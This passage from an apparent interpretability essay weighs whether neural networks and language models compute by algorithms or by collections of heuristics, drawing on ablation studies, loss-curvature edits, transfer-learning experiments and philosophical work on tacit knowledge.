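A noisy version of the exact calculation would also be less accurate near zero. To test other explanations, the researchers fitted simple formulas, called surrogate models, that predict how strongly a language model prefers one answer to the other. The table gives the share of the variation in this preference that each formula explained on new examples, for Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths.

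| What the formula uses | All examples | Margin between −0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Exact differences between the numbers and between the units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| The two differences in coarse steps | 0.836 | 0.749 |

If the mistakes near zero came from random noise in an exact calculation, the coarse cues shouldn't predict the model's preferences there so well. Such cues can mislead. For example, in both "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "130 cm or 1.2 m", the first number is larger and the second unit is larger. A model that used only those two facts would have to answer both questions the same way, and would get one wrong.

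Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the models by finding the parts of the activity that carry the number difference and the unit difference, and replacing them with the corresponding activity from other questions. The answers changed as predicted more often than when they did the same for alternative variables, such as the two quantities converted to a common scale. But they made the predictions by adding the two exact differences, and that sum is the margin. The results therefore fit an exact procedure (compare the numbers, compare the units and add the two differences) at least as well as a bag of heuristics. The case for heuristics depends mostly on the coarse cues in the surrogate models.

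It also depends on the researchers' broad definition of a heuristic, which covers any cue that would sometimes give the wrong answer if used alone. By that definition, each half of the exact formula is a heuristic, and so is the ones column in column addition. The researchers acknowledge that their methods don't identify the mechanism, and say that heuristic and exact computation may coexist in one model. The written reasoning of a related model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, gives some support for this. The model often converted the units correctly, but on easy questions it sometimes only remarked that one quantity was clearly larger.

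### A rule and its exceptions in one network

Forming English past tenses requires both a rule, which turns "jump" into "jumped", and a memory for exceptions such as "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a mathematical version of this problem. Each training example is a list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. Most labels follow one rule, which gives +1 when a certain weighted sum of the numbers is positive. The others are set by coin flips, so the system can only memorize them. After training, the same system has to apply the rule to new examples and recall the random labels.

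A simple linear system can't both learn the rule and recall the exceptions well, because whatever improves its recall of the exceptions makes it learn the rule less accurately. Systems with more capacity can do both well. In one setting, a tenth of the labels were random and there were about 2.2 training examples for each number in the input. The best-tuned system of one type recalled every random label and misclassified 20.8% of new examples, while the lowest error rate any method could achieve was 20.1%.

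The form of these systems matters for the contrast between heuristics and algorithms. For an input x and n training examples x₁ to xₙ, the output is the sign of

w₁K(x, x₁) + w₂K(x, x₂) + … + wₙK(x, xₙ)

where K measures how similar two inputs are and the weights w come from training. Every stored example casts a vote, and the votes add up in no particular order. This looks very much like a bag of heuristics, yet it recovers the rule well enough to come close to the best possible error rate. With the simplest similarity measure, which multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds up the products, all n votes combine into a single weighted sum of the input's numbers. The same system is then n comparisons with memory in one notation and one short rule in another.

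More complex similarity measures have one component that helps learn the rule and others that can be used to memorize the exceptions. Farné and colleagues found a similar trade-off between generalizing and memorizing with photographs, when they gave cats and dogs consistent labels and cars random ones. Deeper networks that learned their own features largely avoided this trade-off, generalizing better while still recalling the random labels.

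A good score on new examples therefore doesn't show how much a network has also memorized. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that compact general mechanisms coexist with simpler heuristics in language models. They recommend asking which mechanisms a model uses for a given task, rather than how to classify language models as a whole. Even one task may not have a single answer, as the two apparent routes for the shift of 13 suggest.

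### Rules and similarity in psychology

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they tried to determine whether people classify things by rules or by similarity to remembered examples. Hahn and Chater described a rule as having a general condition that a new item either meets or doesn't, and similarity as a matter of degree that involves comparing the item with something equally specific. In one kind of experiment, people learn to press a button for longer when they see a larger shape, and then see a shape larger than any before. They press for longer than they ever did in training, whereas someone who copied the closest remembered example would not. Hahn and Chater considered this strong evidence against similarity but not proof of a rule, because a small network that multiplies size by a constant would do the same without storing a rule. They found no decisive test, but thought several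 kinds of evidence together could be persuasive. They also recommended studying how rules and similarity work together. Tenenbaum argued in 1999 that both ways of generalizing are special cases of one theory of learning, but that the distinction might still be useful at the algorithmic level.

### Evidence and definition

Success on new inputs is evidence that a network does more than store its training answers separately. The more the new inputs differ from the old ones, the more the network must be reusing something it learned, whether that is a table with eight entries, a formula or a large set of overlapping rules. Extrapolation to much longer inputs is especially informative because a list with a separate entry for each case soon runs out of entries. Failure is weaker evidence because a limited memory or an occasional error can cause it, as well as a narrow rule. It is more useful when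 researchers can predict which mistakes each explanation would produce, as Sasaki and colleagues did near the boundary.

Turning this evidence into a definition would be a mistake. Hahn (2005) made a similar objection in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?* to a proposed way of distinguishing rules from similarity, arguing that it defined each process by something psychologists had seen as a consequence of that process. If "algorithm" meant "whatever generalizes", saying that a network generalizes because it learned an algorithm would explain nothing. Nor could anyone use the label as a reason to trust the network on untested sums, because they would need to know how it does on those sums before applying the label.

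## Can the way a system learns and breaks draw the line?

The way a system learns and breaks can distinguish a list of separate cases from a mechanism with shared parts, but it can't reliably distinguish a bag of heuristics from an algorithm. If one part of a system contributes to many answers, damaging or retraining that part should change those answers together, whereas a table with an entry for every input should gain and lose answers one at a time. Unlike a test on new inputs, this evidence can distinguish two systems that give the same answer to every possible input. But a heuristic also contributes to many answers, so damaging or retraining it should change those answers together too.

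### A language with 100 sentences

Philosophers developed the idea to explain what people know when they understand a language. In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, such as "John", "Harry", "is bald" and "is happy". Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. One theory of this language lists what each sentence means. Another gives the meaning of each of the 20 names and predicates and a rule for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning.

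Evans thought that one theory could still describe a speaker better than the other. A speaker who fits the word-by-word theory has 20 internal states, one for each word. Two of these states explain how the speaker understands any given sentence, and each state helps with ten sentences. A speaker who fits the list has 100 separate states. Evans called this kind of knowledge "tacit" because speakers can have it without being able to state the theory.

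The two speakers would learn the language differently. Ten sentences can include all 20 words, so a speaker with a state for each word might understand the other 90 after hearing only those ten. The speakers would also lose the language differently. If an injury destroyed the state for "John", the speaker with a state for each word would lose all ten sentences about John at once, and if it also destroyed the state for "is happy", that speaker would lose 19 in total. A speaker with a list could forget "John is happy" and still understand every other sentence about John.

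Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, agreed that such evidence would be highly significant, but he doubted that it favored the word-by-word theory. Someone could keep the list of 100 meanings and add a claim about causes, for instance that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains "John". This objection matters less for networks, because a researcher who adds such claims to a list of heuristics has already accepted that the heuristics share parts.

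Wright also noticed that the word-by-word theory has 21 axioms, or basic statements, while Evans counted only 20 states. The extra axiom, the rule for combining a name with a predicate, has no state of its own. Similarly, researchers can switch off any neuron in a modular addition network, but no separate part holds the even spread of phases that makes the neurons' errors cancel.

Finally, Wright worried that Evans's definitions were circular. Evans defines having the state for "John" as being able to understand "John is happy" if one also has the state for "is happy". But his definition of the state for "is happy" refers back to names like "John".

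### Shared causes and shared revisions

*Interpreting Images*, a book chapter on how people understand pictures, describes a condition that Martin Davies proposed in 1987 and that refers only to whole sentences. Suppose the resources a theory uses to derive the meanings of some sentences are also enough to derive the meaning of another. Then the states that explain how a speaker understands the first sentences must also be enough to explain how the speaker understands the other one. For example, a speaker who understands "Harry is sad" and "John is happy" should already have every state needed to understand "Harry is happy".

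Davies found a counterexample to this condition, in which a person's brain has 100 compartments that each store the meaning of one sentence. By coincidence, the compartments form a grid with a row for each name and a column for each predicate, and nutrients reach them along the rows and columns. If something blocks the supply to a row, the person loses all ten sentences with that row's name, just as if they had forgotten a word. The person satisfies the condition for the word-by-word theory, but has only memorized a list.

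To exclude this case, Davies required that revisions spread as well. If a speaker changes their mind about what "Harry is happy" means, their understanding of other sentences with the same words should change to match. In the grid, rewriting one compartment leaves the other 99 unchanged.

A philosophy blog post, *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), questions whether this escapes the problem, since someone might find a similar counterexample for revisions. One could imagine a list with a device that copies each change to every entry that needs it, but the device would have to contain information about which sentences share a word, so it would be less clear that the speaker had only a list.

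Part of a network can play a role like that of the nutrient supply. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers being added. Removing those heads would damage nearly every sum even if the later layers contained a complete lookup table, because the model couldn't find the right entry without both numbers.

Davies denied that neural networks could meet his requirements for tacit knowledge. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can, and considers the existing evidence convincing but preliminary. In a 2022 experiment she discusses, Meng and colleagues changed a model's internal record of the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin. The model then gave other answers that fitted the change, for example that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. Davies required this kind of spreading revision, though here it concerns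 a fact and not a method of calculation.

However, a bag of heuristics can also satisfy Davies's conditions. In the toy example for 226 − 68, a range rule, a last-digit rule and a remainder rule together picked out 158. A network that gets 152 in this way has the range and remainder rules, and one that gets 188 has the last-digit rule. So a network that can produce both answers has everything it needs for 158. Changing the last-digit rule to promote 9 instead of 8 would change many answers together.

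By Davies's standard, such a network tacitly knows a theory of subtraction that consists of ranges, last digits and remainders. His conditions can help researchers decide which theory describes a network, but not whether that theory counts as an algorithm.

### What ablation can show

Ablation gives researchers the kind of evidence that Evans hoped to get from injuries and forgetting. Removing one part of a system may damage its performance on a single case, a family of cases or all of them. For some exact methods of addition, we can calculate the damage.

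| Method | Missing part | Sums spoiled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table for numbers up to 999 | One entry | 1 of 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Parallel adder for three-digit binary numbers | The carry test that covers all three columns | 4 of 64 | 6% |
| Twenty remainder detectors for addition modulo 91 | The detector for remainder 3 after division by 7 | 1,183 of 8,281 | 14% |
| Column addition for numbers up to 999 | The carry out of the units column | 450,000 of 1,000,000 | 45% |

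When one part is removed, only the full table loses a single case. The other three methods are algorithms by most standards, and each loses a family of cases whose size depends on the missing part. The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues mainly hurt performance on the prompts that a heuristic covered, so they are evidence against a full table but not against a set of coordinated detectors.

Which errors a system makes may be more informative than how many it makes. Column addition without its units carry gives answers that are exactly 10 too small. Without the detector for remainder 3, the modulo-91 method leaves seven possible answers spaced 13 apart. If a network relies on separate rules for size and last digit, removing a size rule should produce answers with the right last digit and the wrong size. Predicting these patterns before removing anything is a much stronger test than only measuring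 the drop in accuracy.

Ablation can also miss shared structure. If a network has spare copies of a part, removing one may change nothing. In a modular addition network with hundreds of neurons, removing one neuron would probably have little effect, even though all the neurons follow the same formula.

### Weights that many texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for shared structure without first choosing neurons or rules to remove. They used the curvature of the loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. If a small change to the weights in some direction makes the loss rise steeply, the loss has high curvature in that direction.

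A memorized passage depends on precise weights, so the loss on that passage is sharply curved. But other passages depend on other directions, and a direction that matters to only one passage has low curvature on average. A direction that many texts use keeps a high average. In simplified form,

average curvature = share of texts that use the direction × curvature on those texts

A direction with a curvature of 100 on one text in a million and 0 on the rest has an average curvature of 0.0001, while a direction with a curvature of 1 on every text has an average of 1.

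The team estimated average curvature for OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, from about 20 million tokens of text. They then edited the MLPs in three of its later layers, keeping only the components that accounted for 60% of the total curvature. Before the edit, the model could recite nearly all of a set of memorized passages word for word. Afterward, it could recite 3.4% of the passages from its training data and 16.1% of a separate set of historical quotations, while its other abilities declined less.

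| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly found that two of the cities had 80 and 160 sheep. It then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The edit also hurt recall of rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy at naming who runs a company fell by 78%, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed.

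Arithmetic therefore seems to depend on weights that matter for few texts. Narrow rules would explain this, but so would an algorithm used only for arithmetic. Sums are rare in ordinary text, so even a component that helped equally with every sum could have low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the directions they removed might contain precise and sophisticated structure, such as the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark described. Measuring curvature on sums alone could show whether the model uses narrow rules or a shared algorithm. A component used for all sums should then have high average curvature, unlike one used for only a few particular sums.

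### Learning a related function

Small networks can have thousands of explanations that fit their activity perfectly, so researchers could use other evidence, such as how easily a network learns something new. In 1948, the psychologist Edward Tolman reported that rodents that had already wandered around a maze learned a route between two points in it faster. He concluded that they had learned a map of the maze.

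In *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, Morrison (2024) proposes defining the algorithm a network implements by how quickly the network learns other functions. His example is a network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the input and then add 2, or add 1 and then double. The two methods give the same output for every number, but they differ in how many changes they need to produce a new function.

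| What the network does now | Changes needed for 4x + 2 | Changes needed for 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles, then adds 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Adds 1, then doubles | 2, giving 4(x + ½) | 1, giving 4(x + 1) |
| Recalls four memorized outputs | 4 | 4 |

A network that doubles first should therefore learn 4x + 2 faster, and a network that adds first should learn 4x + 4 faster. Morrison predicts that a network that only memorized its four outputs wouldn't learn either function faster, because it would have to adjust each output separately.

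This prediction is based on how many outputs change, without regard to the size of the changes. The four outputs have to rise by 2, 4, 6 and 8 to reach 4x + 2, and by 4, 6, 8 and 10 to reach 4x + 4. A network that had memorized them might learn 4x + 2 sooner just because its outputs were closer to the new ones. The problem nearly disappears with inputs from −50 to 50, where the average squared change differs by only about 0.1% between the two functions.

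Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters used that wider range in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm* (2025). They trained 100 small networks on the function 2x + 2. Each network had three hidden layers of eight, four and eight neurons, and started from different random weights. Once a network had learned the function, the researchers retrained it on six pairs of new ones. The first pair was 4x + 2 and 4x + 4, the second was 8x + 2 and 8x + 8, and the others followed the same pattern with multipliers of 10, 12, 16 and 20.

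They counted a network as faster on one function of a pair if its error on that function was lower in more than 60% of the batches in the first pass through the data, excluding batches after both errors had settled. They classified the network only if at least five of the six pairs indicated the same method. By this standard, 13 networks doubled and then added 2, 54 added 1 and then doubled, and the other 33 were unclassified.

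If every pair were a coin flip, the chance of classifying a network would be

2 × (6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 21.9%

because there are six ways to get exactly five matches, one way to get six, and two methods to match. The probability of classifying at least 67 networks out of 100 by luck would be less than one in ten trillion.

That calculation rules out independent coin flips, but the six pairs are very similar. A network that learned 4x + 4 quickly for some unrelated reason would probably learn 8x + 8 quickly too. To check whether the labels were stable, the researchers added pairs with multipliers of 32 and 64 and repeated the classification for all 28 ways of choosing six of the eight pairs. Agreement averaged about 85%, but any two of those choices share at least four pairs.

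Standard analyses didn't reliably separate the two groups. The networks' accuracy didn't distinguish them, even on inputs from 500 to 600, far outside the training range. Both intermediate results, 2x and x + 1, could be read perfectly from every layer, because each is a linear function of the input. Patterns of activity were no more similar within a group than between groups, and the weights differed too slightly to identify a network's group. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on all 101 of each network's adjustable numbers, using 100 different splits of the data. The best classifier was right 65% of the time, while always guessing the most common label was right 54% of the time.

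Measuring learning speed therefore revealed a fairly stable difference that the other methods missed. But nobody has independently confirmed that the difference concerns the order of doubling and adding.

### One detector or two

The researchers' other two experiments examined whether a network handles two cases with one rule or a separate rule for each. They trained 60 networks to label pictures of squares, circles, ellipses and capsules. The correct label depended on the object's color, its area, the background and which of two groups the shape belonged to. If squares and circles formed a group, a network could have a joint detector for both or a separate detector for each.

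To find out which, the researchers retrained the networks on two kinds of new labels. One kind regrouped the shapes, for instance by pairing squares with ellipses. The other kept the groups but reversed the effect of a property such as the background. A network with joint detectors should learn new groups more slowly than one with separate detectors, because it has to tell apart shapes that it had treated alike.

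| Pictures | Joint detectors | Separate detectors | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | 29 | 24 | 7 |
| Three-dimensional objects | 20 | 36 | 4 |

Standard analyses of behavior, activity and weights again didn't reliably separate the groups. The same procedure gave different results for networks with the same design, so if the labels are right, the number of rules doesn't depend only on the units a researcher chooses.

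### A network on which the methods disagree

The researchers also built a tiny network by hand. It multiplies x by one weight and adds another. Both weights are 2, so someone who examines its parts would conclude that it doubles x and then adds 2. When the network was trained only to reduce its error, it learned 4x + 2 faster, and the two methods agreed.

They disagreed when the researchers added a penalty on differences between the weights. The penalty encourages the weights to change together, which suits 4x + 4 because both weights can go from 2 to 4. The network now learned 4x + 4 faster, so judged by learning speed, it counted as adding 1 and then doubling.

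At the start of retraining, the network had the same weights in both cases and gave the same output for every input. If learning speed defines the algorithm, choosing a different learning rule changes which algorithm the network runs, even before any weights change. Morrison accepts this and a similar dependence on training data, and argues that both are less objectionable than they first appear. The method also can't identify an algorithm in a network that can't learn.

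Morrison and colleagues present a dilemma about using learning speed to identify a network's algorithm. If the network's parts determine its algorithm, there is so far no reason to trust learning speed, because nobody has found the parts of the algorithms it suggests. If learning speed determines the algorithm, a network can run an algorithm without having parts that match the algorithm's steps.

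It seems better to treat learning speed as a clue to how a network is organized than as a definition of its algorithm. Someone deciding whether to trust a network's next answer needs to know what the network does now, which doesn't depend on any later training.

### A test for a language model

The labels "algorithm" and "bag of heuristics" don't predict enough, so a decisive test on a language model would have to compare two specific mechanisms. One good candidate is the unsettled question of whether a model gets the last digit of a sum by looking up the digit pair in a table or by adding angles on a circle with ten positions, one for each digit.

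Researchers could retrain copies of a model on two altered versions of addition. In the first, only the last-digit pair 8 + 6 changes, so its sums end in 5 instead of 4. In the second, all ten ordered pairs whose sums end in 4 change in the same way, including 7 + 7 and 9 + 5. A model that uses a table should learn the first version faster, because it has to change one entry instead of ten. A model that adds angles should learn the second version faster, because it represents all ten pairs by the same position after adding them.

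Researchers would have to retrain only the layers that combine the digits. If the later layers could change too, a model with a table might learn the whole family at once by altering a shared feature for "ends in 4". Researchers don't yet know exactly which layers to retrain, since Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers. They would also need to check the results on sums they hadn't used for retraining, and repeat the experiment with different learning rules. If a different version learned faster under a different learning rule, as happened with the handcrafted network, the test wouldn't settle how the model had been adding.

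Ablation could provide a separate check. If the model has a table, researchers should be able to find a part whose removal impairs its answer to 8 + 6 but not to 7 + 7. If it adds angles, damage to the circle's later stages should impair both answers.

Morrison and colleagues caution that the largest language models might need too much retraining data for their method to be practical. But a single digit is a much smaller target than a model's full behavior, and an older open model such as GPT-J would be enough for a first attempt. Before that, researchers could test the whole procedure on two small networks, one built around a table of digit pairs and one known to add angles. If the method couldn't tell those two apart, its results on a language model would mean little.
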